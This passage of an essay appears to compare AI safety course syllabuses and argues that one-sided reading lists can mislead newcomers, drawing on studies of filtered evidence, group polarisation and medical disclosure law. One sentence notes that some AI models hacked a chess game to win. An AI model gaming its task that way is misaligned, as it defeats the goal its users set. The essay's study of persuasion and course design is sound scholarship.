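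MIT's course has more readings but includes less disagreement. MAIA's *Week 4*, on how AI could cause a catastrophe, lists 24 items: five core, seven recommended and 12 for further reading. None was written to argue against the five premises. The closest is the last item, a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the chatbots of the time made no measurable difference to plans for a biological attack. One of the week's objectives is for fellows to be able to explain why its main ideas are "central to concerns about advanced AI systems", which they could do without asking whether the ideas are correct.

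The first week is a little more balanced. MAIA's *Week 1* asks fellows to understand the main arguments for both acceleration and slowdown. The further reading includes the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower. But MAIA sets no work between meetings, and the group doesn't expect to cover the further reading together, so optional reading is very close to absent from a course like this. MAIA's *Week 8*, the final session, is about doing safety research and finding a career in it. Fellows discuss how to judge whether a problem is important and neglected, but they use this to compare research agendas within AI safety.

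The spring 2025 curriculum sometimes assigns a reply to an objection without assigning the objection itself. Its third week requires "Continuous Doesn't Mean Slow", which answers people who expect gradual progress to leave plenty of time, but nothing by anyone who holds that view. Participants will learn that the objection exists and believe that it has been answered. The course ends with policy, tests of AI models and a 35-minute reading on careers in alignment. Its readings are one-sided by the definition above.

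The Columbia course covers almost the same topics in the same order, so the two may share a template. If they do, adding a serious critique required changing only the final week.

USC's overview is harder to place on the scale. AI Safety USC wants participants to form their own views instead of deferring, and provides discussion questions with the readings. It also says that organisers will sometimes adjust the curriculum "in real time" to suit the group. They could use that freedom to add a session on a doubt that participants couldn't resolve, which would put the objection at the top of the scale, or to add another week on interpretability. Stating an aim of independent thought is common and takes no effort. Abungu, in a syllabus on AI governance, also tells students to "generate your own opinions". Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List*, from a fellowship on strategy, is more open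 about its slant than most. Its compiler warns that the selection reflects "my opinionated views" and suggests that readers check how well the predictions have turned out. The warning helps readers allow for the slant, but they still have to find opposing views themselves.

### Courses that begin with the disagreement

The Harvard course started with the argument that Columbia's group reached in its last week. Before the first class, students read "AI as Normal Technology", the *AI 2027* scenario, and a study measuring how long a task AI can complete. Jay and colleagues list objections that students raised to *AI 2027*, with answers. One student thought the timeline unrealistic because people take time to adopt new technology. Atticus replied that the danger in the scenario comes from competition and from AI that companies might use only inside their own labs, so it doesn't depend on the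 public adopting AI. Another student asked why export controls on chips were not the top priority, and one of the scenario's authors answered that the US would squander even a two-year lead. Students got answers to several objections in this one session and could judge whether they were convincing.

The disagreement was also relevant to the sixth class of *CS 2881R*, which covered recursive self-improvement, where Narayanan and Kapoor differ most from the *AI 2027* team. Barak (2025) lists an essay called "The Case Against the Singularity" among the additional resources for that class. Barak had planned the class in advance, so this isn't an example of students changing the course, but they could use the first week's objections to judge the later reading.

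Boaz Barak, who taught the course, also works at OpenAI. He told students about the conflict of interest and said he would count it a great success if they went on to work in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. So an instructor can hope to send people into the field and still open with its critics.

The political economy course opens with four accounts of where AI is heading. Besides *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology", students read an article that treats large AI models as cultural and social technologies, comparable to libraries or markets, and one on unresolved debates about AI's future. The second week covers evidence on AI's economic effects, and later weeks draw on sociology, law, history and journalism. Students will learn that informed people disagree about what kind of thing AI is, but the syllabus has no technical reading on how training produces unintended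 goals. Someone could finish the course well equipped to argue about premises 3 and 4 but hardly able to evaluate premise 2, which is the opposite of the gap in the student groups' courses.

Neither university course is a fair standard for a student group. Harvard's course had 13 classes of two and three-quarter hours, compulsory attendance, and students who were already comfortable with machine learning and mathematical proof. A fellowship that meets for two hours a week has less than half the total time and often has to explain what a neural network is. It is more useful to compare the order of the readings, because moving an essay from the last week to the first takes no extra time.

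### How far the comparison goes

These seven syllabuses are a small sample, chosen because they were available, so they can't show how common one-sided courses are. Groups that publish detailed curricula may differ from those that don't.

Some of these lists are also based on others, so they reflect fewer independent decisions than their number suggests. TAISI (2025), a Toronto group, describes its alignment curriculum as almost a copy of BlueDot's. BASIS, a student group at Berkeley, adapted its policy fellowship from one at Harvard. Twenty groups may leave out the objections because they use the same reading list, not because 20 organisers each considered the objections and decided to omit them. A single change by BlueDot or Harvard can therefore reach many groups.

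A syllabus usually shows whether an objection is absent, optional or required, and sometimes whether organisers planned to discuss it, but not how the discussion actually goes. A facilitator who likes arguing may turn a one-sided reading list into a lively debate, while another may skip the only critique because the group is running late. One person who had taken an EA fellowship at university recalled a facilitator who used the discussion guide inconsistently, if at all.

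### The "What do you think?" week

EA groups had a place for criticism in their introductory programme before most AI safety groups existed. The programme has a week called "What do you think?", just before a final week on putting the ideas into practice. It encourages participants to form independent impressions, meaning what they would believe from their own understanding of the arguments, setting aside what other people believe.

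Your independent impression can differ from the belief you act on. Suppose you find the argument for premise 2 unconvincing but know that many researchers accept it. You might reasonably act as if the premise had a fair chance of being true. That would partly be deference, which means adopting a belief because people you think know better hold it. In a discussion, though, it helps to give your independent impression. If eight people in a group accept premise 2 because they trust the same expert, they can look like eight people who have checked the argument, and the one person who found a flaw in it may keep quiet.

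The week's further reading runs to about 40 items. It includes attacks from outside EA, such as the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's "Stop the Robot Apocalypse", and complaints by members about deference and about how EA groups recruit. Other items question EA's methods, including its use of expected value, or discuss whether its moral principles lead to absurd conclusions. The list also includes replies to critics, such as a page where the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports EA groups, answers common objections.

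Forty items is far too many for a week. They are optional, so a participant could easily read none of them, and the list doesn't achieve much on the scale. The more valuable part of the design is a session in which participants are supposed to say what they think before anyone asks what they will do. An AI safety group would have to replace most of the readings, since few concern premises 1 to 4. Some would still be relevant to premise 5, such as those on Pascal's mugging and on how hard it is to predict the long-run effects of our actions. Of the introductory courses in the table, only AGI Strategy clearly has something similar, since it places its objections and assessment just before the unit on contributing.

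### What participants have asked for

One person who took AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course that Ngo designed, wrote afterwards that they wished it had contained more counterarguments to classic AI risk. They had heard that Stanford's group had changed its version to include more. This is second-hand, but it suggests that the request wasn't unusual. The participant still valued the course because it had taught them the vocabulary and the main threats, made them more confident about asking questions, and helped them notice when prominent people disagreed.

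They also thought some of the technical material, such as adversarial techniques for supervising advanced AI, was of little use to someone trying to judge how large the risk is. An organiser who says there is no room for objections might therefore find room by cutting some of that material. A future researcher may need those techniques, but a newcomer still deciding whether to believe the case probably needs Grace's essay more.

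A microbiologist working on science and innovation in Nigeria makes a different criticism in *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*. The piece praises the course for treating AGI as a problem of incentives and institutions, and for pushing participants to build something. But it says many discussions of strategy have a "structural blind spot" because they assume strong institutions, reliable infrastructure and coordinated government, which much of the world lacks. This casts doubt on whether the proposed solutions would work outside a few rich countries, though it doesn't refute any of the five premises. A list of objections taken only from debates among American and British writers would probably leave this criticism out.

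In 2023, a philosophy lecturer posted the syllabus for a university course on AI risk, and one reader asked how far the course would acknowledge vigorous disagreement. The reader mostly agreed with the lecturer's apparent views, but worried that students might be unable to tell apart facts that almost nobody disputes, claims that the lecturer firmly believed but colleagues would think crazy, and the lecturer's best guesses. A facilitator could address much of this worry by saying which of these applies to each reading, without assigning anything new.

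Organisers who plan to add material to a course don't always plan to add objections. In a comment on *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant's favourable account of another introductory course, someone on the course team called the course's book imperfect but "relatively compelling" on the risk of an AI takeover. They expected to add other resources, especially on the AI safety field and on what participants could do next.

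These accounts come from a handful of people who chose to write in public. One reader told the Nigerian scientist they had found no other first-person account of AGI Strategy. Some participants, including people who liked their course, want more objections, but we can't tell from these accounts how many do. The accounts may well understate the demand, since someone who left after two weeks because nobody took their doubts seriously has little reason to post a review on a forum for people already concerned about AI risk.

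## Whether one-sided reading lists mislead

Some participants want to hear more objections, but a course doesn't have to teach whatever its participants ask for. A more serious complaint is that one-sided courses leave people with beliefs that their reading can't justify, even if every reading is accurate. The argument has four premises:

- Organisers choose the readings because they support the case for concern.
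- Newcomers can't correct for that choice.
- They therefore become more confident than their evidence warrants.
- The people most likely to notice the mistake lose patience and leave, so the group doesn't correct it.

The claim about organisers is largely true of any one-sided course, although organisers also pick readings because they are short, clear or well known. The other claims need evidence.

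### What a selected reading list is worth

Evidence is filtered when somebody has chosen it because it supports a conclusion. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, though you don't know which side. He flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If he had decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If his rule was to report every head and no tails, you can work out that the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails. You therefore need to know how he chose which flips to report before you can judge what his report shows, even though it is true.

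The same reasoning applies to a reading list. Suppose 60% of the available arguments favour concern if the risk from AI is high, and 40% do if it is low. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high then reads five arguments, all of which favour concern.

If somebody drew the five readings at random, each is 1.5 times as likely to appear when the risk is high as when it is low (60% divided by 40%). Together they multiply the odds of high risk by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The reader began with odds of 1 to 9, so the new odds are 7.6 to 9, a probability of about 46%.

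If an organiser picked the five arguments from a large pool because they were favourable, the reader learns almost nothing from them. The organiser could have found five whether favourable arguments made up 60% of the pool or 40%, so the reader's estimate should stay at 10%. A reader who moves to 46% anyway might be right about the risk, but they would have reached the same estimate if the risk had been low.

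This result depends on the pool being large. If only a few good arguments exist, the reader learns something from the fact that an organiser could find five on one side. The table is based on the assumptions that the reader knows the size of the pool and that the organiser would always have listed five favourable arguments if that many existed.

| Arguments in the pool | Estimate after reading five chosen for being favourable |
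|---|---|
| 5 | 46% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | Just over 10% |

Nobody knows how many independent arguments there are about AI risk. Many of the objections on Yampolskiy's list overlap, and so do many readings on the other side. Five articles that all rest on the claim that AI systems will seek power are closer to one argument than to five. Real organisers also leave out favourable arguments they think are bad, which makes their selection more informative than it is in the model. A reader of a one-sided list should therefore usually move a little, but nowhere near as far as 46%.

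Arguments also differ from coin flips because readers can check them. Someone who has followed a proof doesn't need to know why the teacher chose it. A participant can confirm that some AI models hacked a chess game to win, and can follow the reasoning for why almost any goal would give a system a reason to stay switched on. Yudkowsky himself warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. People who already know a subject have usually heard their own side's best points, so they have no reason to suppose that better ones are missing.

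He makes an exception for people who are hearing an argument for the first time and from one side only, which describes most people on an introductory course. They can check the steps, but they may not know which ones are doubtful. Grace's comparison between human values and human faces can help them see which ones to question, and few newcomers would think of it on their own. Hearing the other side can also make people more confident. Yudkowsky suggests that nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes.

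Even an organiser who wants a balanced list has to choose from what people have written. In 2023 a forecaster who put the chance of doom from AI at around 10% said that much higher estimates seemed untrustworthy because a small, intelligent community had spent a long time producing arguments for concern, and no community had put the same effort into looking for arguments against. Another forecaster compared this to Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so even a fair-minded reader may find that the defenders have an answer to everything. The second forecaster added that having such answers doesn't make a view false, since defenders of evolution had compiled similar sets of answers to creationists.

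One critic replied that people had argued about AI risk for so long that anyone could find the main points on both sides with a few more minutes of searching, and that extra effort on one side matters much less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. This is a good answer for arguments that someone has already written up. But Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, now the best-known objection, came out two years after this 2023 exchange, so readers at the time could not have found it by searching.

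### Whether newcomers can correct for the selection

People often fail to allow for missing arguments even when they know exactly what is missing. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students short accounts of six legal cases and asked them to guess how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors were other students who had read both sides' arguments. Some guessers read only one side's arguments and were repeatedly reminded in the instructions that the jurors had read more.

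Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments guessed 12.3 jurors on average, those who read only the defendant's guessed 9.5, and those who read both guessed 11.3. Students who read one side were slightly more confident than those who read both, but their guesses were no more accurate overall and were less accurate in some conditions. When the researchers replaced the written arguments with films of actors playing lawyers, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew to nearly five jurors.

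The bias was largest when both sides had strong, evenly matched arguments, and small when the jurors nearly all agreed. If the objections to the case for concern are as weak as some organisers think, leaving them out may do little harm. Leaving out an objection would do the most harm when people who have heard the whole argument still disagree about it, as they seem to about what goals training produces.

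Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, found a similar mistake in a task without arguments. Participants earned money for accurately estimating the average of six numbers between 50 and 150. After seeing one number, they guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the other numbers on the side they had guessed, but not all of those on the opposite side. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

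For example, someone who guessed "above" might see 110, 130, 150 and 150. The two hidden numbers must be below 100, so the best guess for each is 70, and the best estimate of the average is about 113. The average of the visible numbers is 135. Many participants gave the average of the numbers they could see, while many others corrected fully for the hidden ones. Among those who used a consistent method, hardly anyone fell in between. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong neglect of selection, in a game where people made investment decisions after learning how other people's investments had turned out.

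Enke's follow-up experiments suggest that people ignored the hidden numbers because they didn't think of them. Participants ignored them more often when the visible numbers were harder to work with, even though the hidden ones were just as easy to infer. Someone trying to understand neural networks, reward functions and export controls in the same month may likewise not think about what the reading list omits.

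Both teams also found that a small prompt helped a lot. An on-screen reminder of the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half. Brenner and colleagues asked some students whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read, which reduced the gap between the one-sided groups from 7.1 jurors to 2.7. On average the students expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker, so they had failed to think about the other side until asked, rather than dismissed it.

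Asking the same question about any reading would take a facilitator less than a minute. The question would probably help less than it did in the experiment, because the students there could predict the missing legal arguments from the background to the case, whereas a newcomer asked to imagine the best reply to premise 2 may think only of unplugging the computer.

These experiments don't show that newcomers to AI safety can't correct for selection. The students couldn't look anything up, had no personal interest in the cases, and were predicting other people's votes rather than deciding what to believe about something important. Course participants have several weeks and can look things up online. But the experiments do undermine one common defence of one-sided courses, that everyone knows an AI safety group will argue for AI safety. Brenner and colleagues' students knew they had seen only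 one side, and seeing only that side still biased them.

Experienced people sometimes make the correction deliberately. In a reply to the forecaster, someone who worked at 80,000 Hours said they found the arguments of highly worried experts persuasive, then lowered the resulting estimate to about 5% because they worried about selection. Another reader asked why people settled on 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000. Readers who know that a list is selective can't tell from that alone how much to discount it, and reading the missing arguments is easier than guessing how good they are.

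### What discussion adds

Discussion can make up for a one-sided reading list if participants bring their own doubts, but it can also increase the bias. Group polarisation is the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further after talking to each other. Brauer et al. (1995) describe two of the classic experiments. In 1969 Moscovici and Zavalloni found that French students who thought well of de Gaulle and poorly of Americans held both opinions more strongly after discussing them. A year later Myers and Bishop found that when people discussed race with others who had similar attitudes, the gap between the more and less prejudiced groups grew.

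In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 people from two Colorado cities discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder became more liberal on these issues, while groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative.

Psychologists have two main explanations for group polarisation. People may want to compare well with the rest of the group, or they may hear more arguments for the side that most members already favour. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments, with 455 undergraduates, that tested these explanations against each other by splitting groups evenly between two opinions. The two halves should move apart if people want to compare well with those who agree with them, and together if arguments matter more. They moved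 much closer together, and the shift was much larger than the usual polarising effect.

This result matters for courses because the reading list supplies many of the arguments people use in discussion. If the supply of arguments drives polarisation, a one-sided list could push even an initially undecided group towards concern. The experiments didn't test this, since their participants brought their own opinions and arguments.

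Like the groups in these experiments, a reading group is small and its members often lean the same way, particularly when organisers select people who are already looking for work in the field. But newcomers to AI safety may have no settled opinion to exaggerate, and they usually don't belong to opposing political camps. They also have a facilitator who can ask for counterarguments, although a facilitator who wants recruits may not do so.

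Reading materials seem to make a difference. Sunstein (2000) notes that groups run by the political scientist James Fishkin don't systematically polarise, and attributes this to a setting in which participants receive materials on each issue. For example, in America in One Room, a 2019 experiment that PolicyEd describes, the organisers gave 523 Americans briefings with expert opinions from the left and the right, then put them into moderated groups of 10 to 12. A section of MAIA's fellowship is about the same size and also has leaders, so the biggest difference may be the briefing.

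Recruiting people who disagree may not be enough. Inside Higher Ed reported on a study of 42 discussions among 671 adults about who should go to college. A wider range of opinions in the room did little to make people question their own beliefs. Each group met only once, and someone might question a belief more in the sixth week of a course than in the first hour. Even so, an organiser shouldn't assume that one sceptical student will make up for a one-sided reading list.

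Participants asked at the end of a course whether it changed their minds may underestimate how much it polarised them. *Partisan underestimation of the polarizing influence of group discussion* reports two experiments in which groups of four to six like-minded people discussed politicians. Their attitudes became more extreme, and they then remembered their earlier attitudes as more extreme than they had been. An organiser can measure the change better by asking participants how probable they think a claim is before the first reading and again after the last.

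### Who leaves

A one-sided course may also affect who finishes it. In 2022, someone who had been put off by their university's EA group but later came to appreciate the movement's ideas wrote a long criticism of how such groups recruit. The essay describes a friend who joined an introductory EA fellowship elsewhere. In the first session, the organisers set out the basic arguments and invited criticism, which he offered. They thanked him but gave no satisfying reply, then spent the following sessions building on the claims he doubted without returning to his criticism.

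This is an especially frustrating form of token inclusion. The organisers asked for objections and probably thought of themselves as open-minded, but to the friend, the invitation looked like a way to appear to offer a choice while pushing people in one direction.

The essay generalises from this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice has met communists, crypto enthusiasts and other people with strange, confident ideas. She expects organisers to have arguments that she can't answer on the spot, so she suspends judgement. When they thank her for an objection and carry on, she is unimpressed. Bob arrived at university feeling aimless and would like someone to tell him what to do. The arguments amaze him, and he wants them to be true because they offer him important work and a group of friends. An organiser who has to produce committed members will find talking to Bob more rewarding. If this happens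 in many groups, the movement gradually fills with people like Bob, some of whom become the next organisers.

The problem is hard to see from inside a group because people who leave seldom explain why, while committed members are easy to count. A former organiser at Columbia later made similar complaints. The critic also argued that losing people like Alice would be especially harmful to AI safety, because a few exceptional researchers do much of the valuable work and tend to be unusually good at questioning arguments.

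Commenters pointed out that there was little evidence for this. One called the stories anecdotes and noted that it is just as easy to invent Cindy, a sharp, independent sceptic who likes the group, and Dennis, an aimless believer who joins a different society. The same commenter thought that groups could also lose talented people by trying too hard not to look like a cult. These are fair criticisms. The story about the friend shows that a group can handle an objection badly, but Alice and Bob only illustrate a theory about how often that matters.

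Another commenter thought the friend's experience should worry organisers even if they only want to recruit AI safety researchers. Someone who hears an introductory argument and immediately finds a sensible objection is the sort of person who might make progress on alignment. The commenter didn't expect organisers to have a perfect answer. They can admit that they don't know, suggest something to read, or say which later session will cover the question. Any of these takes less time than replacing a good student who leaves.

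Doubters can also disappear without anyone treating them badly. Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes the economist Philip Trammell's explanation. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and those who aren't convinced stop there. The rest hear a second round, and so on. After a few rounds, nearly everyone who has studied the claim in depth believes it, whether or not it is true.

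Suppose that 100 newcomers consider an argument with five steps, each of which 70% of people accept, and that anyone who rejects a step leaves. Only 17 will remain, and they will all agree with each other. If they ask the other 83 why they left, they will hear several different objections, each of which most people would reject. The 17 could easily conclude that the critics are confused, even though most of the newcomers rejected at least one step of the argument.

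In real courses, some people who doubt a premise stay because they enjoy the discussion, and many who accept every premise leave because they have exams. Georgia Tech's report that fewer than a fifth of fellows become engaged members fits the example, but it would also fit a group whose members were just busy. Organisers could learn more by asking people who dropped out. The 2022 essay suggests offering them pizza in return for their honest opinion.

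Raemon, commenting on Noosphere89's post, objected that critics can also fail by engaging badly. For some time Raemon had hesitated to fully accept the case for concern, because a clever arguer might make such a complicated case sound convincing even if it were false. Reading critics' replies over four years, including Hanson's, helped change Raemon's mind because they seemed to miss the main points. Noosphere89 accepted that bad criticism is some evidence for a view, but thought that selection limits how much anyone can learn from it. Both points favour putting objections on the reading list, since people can't tell whether the critics' objections are bad without reading them.

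### Groups that look for the answer themselves

*University groups as impact-driven truth-seeking teams* proposes a more radical response, in which an EA student group stops giving students conclusions to accept and instead works like a small research team trying to find out how to do the most good. Members would research arguments and present them to each other, debate which problem is most pressing, and keep shared documents with the reasons for and against each one. They would also try to calculate the benefits in spreadsheets and read well beyond the EA Forum. They could still defer to experts, but they should know when they are deferring and preferably form an independent impression first.

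Some students would probably conclude that the movement is wrong about what matters most. Under the proposal, this would count as a success if they had reasoned well, because the goal is to solve the most pressing problems rather than to enlarge the movement.

The post calls its idea rough and untested, and raises several doubts. Busy students may not want to join a research team, and those who dislike maths, economics or philosophy may stay away even if they could do a lot of good. The post also concedes that the world might be better off with many more committed EA members than with many more people who are good at comparing causes. One commenter replied that the standard EA programme already has three weeks on principles, including "What do you think?", and that abstract debate can put students off. The commenter had heard of early groups that worked rather like the proposed teams, and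 suggested a compromise in which members investigate a possible cause at workshops or short events.

The proposal deals with the selection of readings better than with the people who leave. A student who has to find the best objection to premise 2 will at least learn that one exists. But the student will mostly find published work, which may also be one-sided, and a beginner may choose a weak objection that is easy to refute. An AI safety group also has a narrower subject than an EA group and can't spend a term comparing the world's problems. It could instead apply the method to one of the five premises, starting with a short list of serious critics so that students don't have to rely on the first search results.

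### Scepticism from elsewhere

The best defence of a one-sided course is that participants have already heard the other side. They have spent years among people who think an AI takeover is science fiction, so a course that gave only the missing arguments could make their views more balanced. In the 2023 exchange, the critic who thought the main arguments were easy to find also thought the wider culture pushed people away from AI risk more strongly than the AI safety community pushed them towards it. The critic found the idea of AI overthrowing humanity inherently hard to take seriously, and had needed time and like-minded people to consider it properly.

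The earlier calculation shows how this could work for a reader who takes every argument at face value. Five sceptical arguments from friends and newspapers would reduce this reader's estimate from 10% to about 1.4%, and five favourable ones from a course would bring it back to 10%, so the two biased sources would cancel out.

This defence works only if the reader has heard the sceptical arguments and hasn't heard the favourable ones. People who apply for an AI safety course are more likely than most to have read something alarming about AI. A reader who has gone from 10% to 46% after five favourable arguments, and then takes five more at face value, will end up at about 86%. BlueDot's target participant, who already doubts that the AI companies have a serious plan, is probably closer to this reader than to one who has heard only sceptics. The defence is more convincing for a short public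 talk, or for a fellowship that attracts curious students who know little about AI.

Popular scepticism also tends to focus on other issues. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds that doubts about existential risk have had plenty of media coverage but little rigorous academic treatment. One common argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. This could be a good reason to reject premise 5, but it doesn't challenge premises 1 to 4. Someone could hear it every week and still not know why training might produce an AI with harmless goals, or whether controls outside the model would be enough.

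If a course leaves out objections, participants will compare the best case for concern with whatever objections they happen to remember. A student who arrives thinking "it's just science fiction" and hears a good answer may reasonably feel that the course has dealt with the sceptics. The student then becomes more confident without having encountered a serious objection.

Organisers can check whether this defence applies to their own group by asking everyone at the first session to write down the best objection they know to each of the five premises. If most people can describe something like Grace's doubts about goals or Narayanan and Kapoor's case for outside control, the course can spend its time on the arguments for the premises. Where people leave blanks, or write only that computers can be unplugged, they haven't yet heard the stronger objections.

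## Whether newcomers need the objections to choose freely

A one-sided course can lead people to the truth. Suppose every premise of the case for concern is correct, and a student who has heard nothing else leaves university to work on AI safety. She believes nothing false, but she may still have a complaint against the organisers, because she gave up her degree without hearing reasons that might have changed her mind. Her complaint depends on four claims, none of which says that the case for concern is wrong:

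- Some participants make large changes to their lives partly because of a course.
- Anyone who encourages a choice like that owes the person the information that bears on it.
- The main objections are part of that information.
- Participants won't reliably find the objections in time unless the course supplies them.

Kairos reports that more people are leaving university or well-paid jobs, which supports the first claim, at least for a small minority. The experiments on one-sided evidence give some support to the last claim, since people often don't think about what they haven't seen. The claims about what organisers owe need more argument.

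### What doctors have to disclose

Lawyers have argued for decades about how much a doctor must tell a patient. A professional standard requires doctors to disclose what other competent doctors would, while a reasonable-person standard requires them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court abandoned the professional standard for advice about risks. Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk because she thought that most women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean, and that this would be against their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and the lack of oxygen caused a catastrophic injury.

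The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The judges reasoned that doctors' medical training lets them assess how dangerous a birth is, but not how much danger the mother should accept. They allowed doctors to withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, but not merely because the patient might then make a choice the doctor considers bad.

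Under a professional standard, AI safety courses would need to include only what a typical organiser includes. Only two of the five introductory courses compared earlier clearly require any objections, so this standard would excuse most of the others. Groups also copy each other's reading lists, so an omission could become acceptable just by spreading. The reasonable-person standard avoids this problem because it would have an organiser include any objection that a sensible person in the participant's position would want to consider before choosing.

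An organiser needn't include every objection. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* describes a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court imagined a patient with ten possible treatments. If the doctor, with the support of a responsible body of medical opinion, judges only four reasonable, she needn't mention the other six. But she must explain all four, including the ones she wouldn't choose herself. Similarly, an organiser can leave out the claim that AI only repeats experts' answers, but he can't leave out Grace's doubts about goals just because he finds them unconvincing.

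AI safety organisers have no equivalent of a responsible body of medical opinion. If they consult only people who accept the case for concern, most objections will look unreasonable, so they would have to ask some informed critics which objections belong on the list.

*Montgomery* also allows patients to decline to hear about risks, and participants can likewise skip the objections if they have already weighed them or don't want them. Under the same ruling, a doctor does not meet the duty to inform by "bombarding" a patient with technical information she can't be expected to grasp, and a reading group wouldn't meet a similar duty by handing out a list of 40 optional critiques.

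The comparison is far from perfect. Organisers don't operate on anyone, participants have weeks to look things up, and people can often return to an old career. The obstetrician also withheld information for the patient's own sake, whereas an organiser might withhold objections for the sake of everyone. If one more researcher could slightly reduce a danger to billions of people, that might matter more than one student's right to an informed choice. But the same reasoning would also justify inventing evidence, which few organisers would defend. It also assumes that hearing objections would put off people who would otherwise have done useful work.

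### Two students

What a reasonable person would want to know depends on the choice. Ines has been to one session of a reading group and is deciding whether to risk two hours on another. She should know what the group is for and that informed people disagree with it, but the group doesn't owe her a summary of Narayanan and Kapoor before week two.

Tom has finished the course and is thinking of leaving his chemistry degree to look for work in AI safety. He needs to know much more, including some objections that might not matter to other participants. Graduating first may look like missing his chance to help if he expects AGI within three years, but he would lose little by finishing the degree if AGI is 20 years away. The objection that powerful AI is far off therefore bears directly on his decision, even though it doesn't show that AI will be safe. He also needs the objections to premise 5,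 including the possibility that others would do the work anyway.

These objections may matter to a newcomer even if the organiser thinks they have only a small chance of being right. In *Montgomery*, the judges also said that percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material. They cited an earlier case about a roughly 1% risk that chickenpox in pregnancy would cause brain damage, which a doctor might consider insubstantial and a mother might not. They also cited an Australian patient who was already blind in one eye, and so had more reason than most to care about a risk to the other. If Tom's visa depends on his enrolment, or he has no savings, a modest chance of failing to find a job should matter more to him than to a classmate with rich parents.

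Ines could end up in Tom's position without making any decision that looked large. She might come back next week, join a project, spend a summer on research and then apply for a job. If organisers wait until she announces a plan to leave university, they may be too late, because by then she may have friends in the group and a reputation for caring about AI risk. It would be better to cover the main objections before the course first asks people to make career plans. Anyone who later asks for advice about a drastic step should hear the objections that apply to their own situation.

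### What a teacher may present as settled

While disclosure is about choices, philosophers of education have asked a related question about beliefs, which is when a teacher may try to persuade students that something is true. They call teaching directive if the teacher intends to persuade students of a particular answer, and non-directive if she intends not to. The distinction doesn't depend on how much students talk, since a teacher can steer a discussion towards a conclusion she chose beforehand.

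In 1981 the philosopher Robert Dearden proposed that a matter is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it without being unreasonable. Michael Hand, a philosopher of education, has developed and defended this as the epistemic criterion. Under this criterion, a teacher should treat a question as open if reasonable, informed people can disagree about the answer, and should otherwise teach the correct answer as correct.

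The Philosophy of Education Society of Great Britain's *Reading Task* (2026), a guide to one of Hand's papers, explains why he rejects two rival criteria for when a question is open. Under the behavioural criterion, a question is open whenever people disagree about it. Hand rejects this because some people think the Earth is flat, and schools shouldn't be neutral about that. Under the political criterion, a moral question is open if the state's public values, such as basic rights, don't favour either side. Hand replies that the state shouldn't force anyone to eat well, but schools can still encourage it. In his own example, sexuality, he found no rationally defensible argument that homosexual acts are wrong, so he concluded that schools should teach that such acts are morally acceptable, however many people disagree.

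Other philosophers have criticised Hand's reasons for the criterion. In *When to teach for belief*, Tillson (2017) identifies two of these reasons and finds neither convincing. The first is that students may conclude that evidence doesn't settle anything if a teacher stays neutral about a claim with compelling evidence. Tillson replies that a maths teacher who withholds the answer doesn't make students think there isn't one. The second is that a teacher who persuades students of something the evidence leaves open must have used more than evidence. Tillson replies that an honest argument can give one person good reason to believe something that another person can reasonably doubt.

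Tillson still applies the criterion to what he calls momentous propositions, those that people would suffer for getting wrong. If only doctors knew that smoking causes cancer, they would have a duty to tell smokers without being asked. Many AI safety organisers feel they are in the doctors' position. If AI might kill everyone, few subjects are more momentous, which is a good reason to run a course but not to teach the conclusion as settled. For that, Tillson looks for a consensus among experts, so a teacher's own certainty isn't enough.

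Tillson's later version of the criterion, in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (2023), suits AI risk better. He says that schools should promote confidence in a claim in proportion to the evidence. A facilitator who follows this can avoid both announcing that premise 2 is true and treating every estimate as equally good. She can try to move someone who puts the premise's probability at 1% or 99%, while accepting that informed people may settle anywhere in a wide range between.

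It would be odd, though, for a facilitator who has devoted her career to AI safety to pretend she has no opinion. Warnick and Smith, in *The Controversy Over Controversies*, propose "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher says which position she finds most reasonable and why, then asks students to think about how she might be wrong. Tillson worries that sustained advocacy can still push students towards the teacher's view. He also points out that teachers steer discussions with small signals, such as nodding at one comment, raising an eyebrow at another, or challenging only those they disagree with. A facilitator can do all of this while believing she is neutral.

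### Applying the criterion to the five premises

The epistemic criterion doesn't give one answer for the whole case for concern, because each premise combines facts that hardly any informed people dispute with predictions that many of them dispute.

| Premise | What a course can teach as settled | What it should teach as open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will build AI that outperforms them and pursues long-term goals | Companies are trying to, and AI already outperforms most people at some intellectual work | When AI will do so at most intellectual work, and whether it first needs long experience of the real world |
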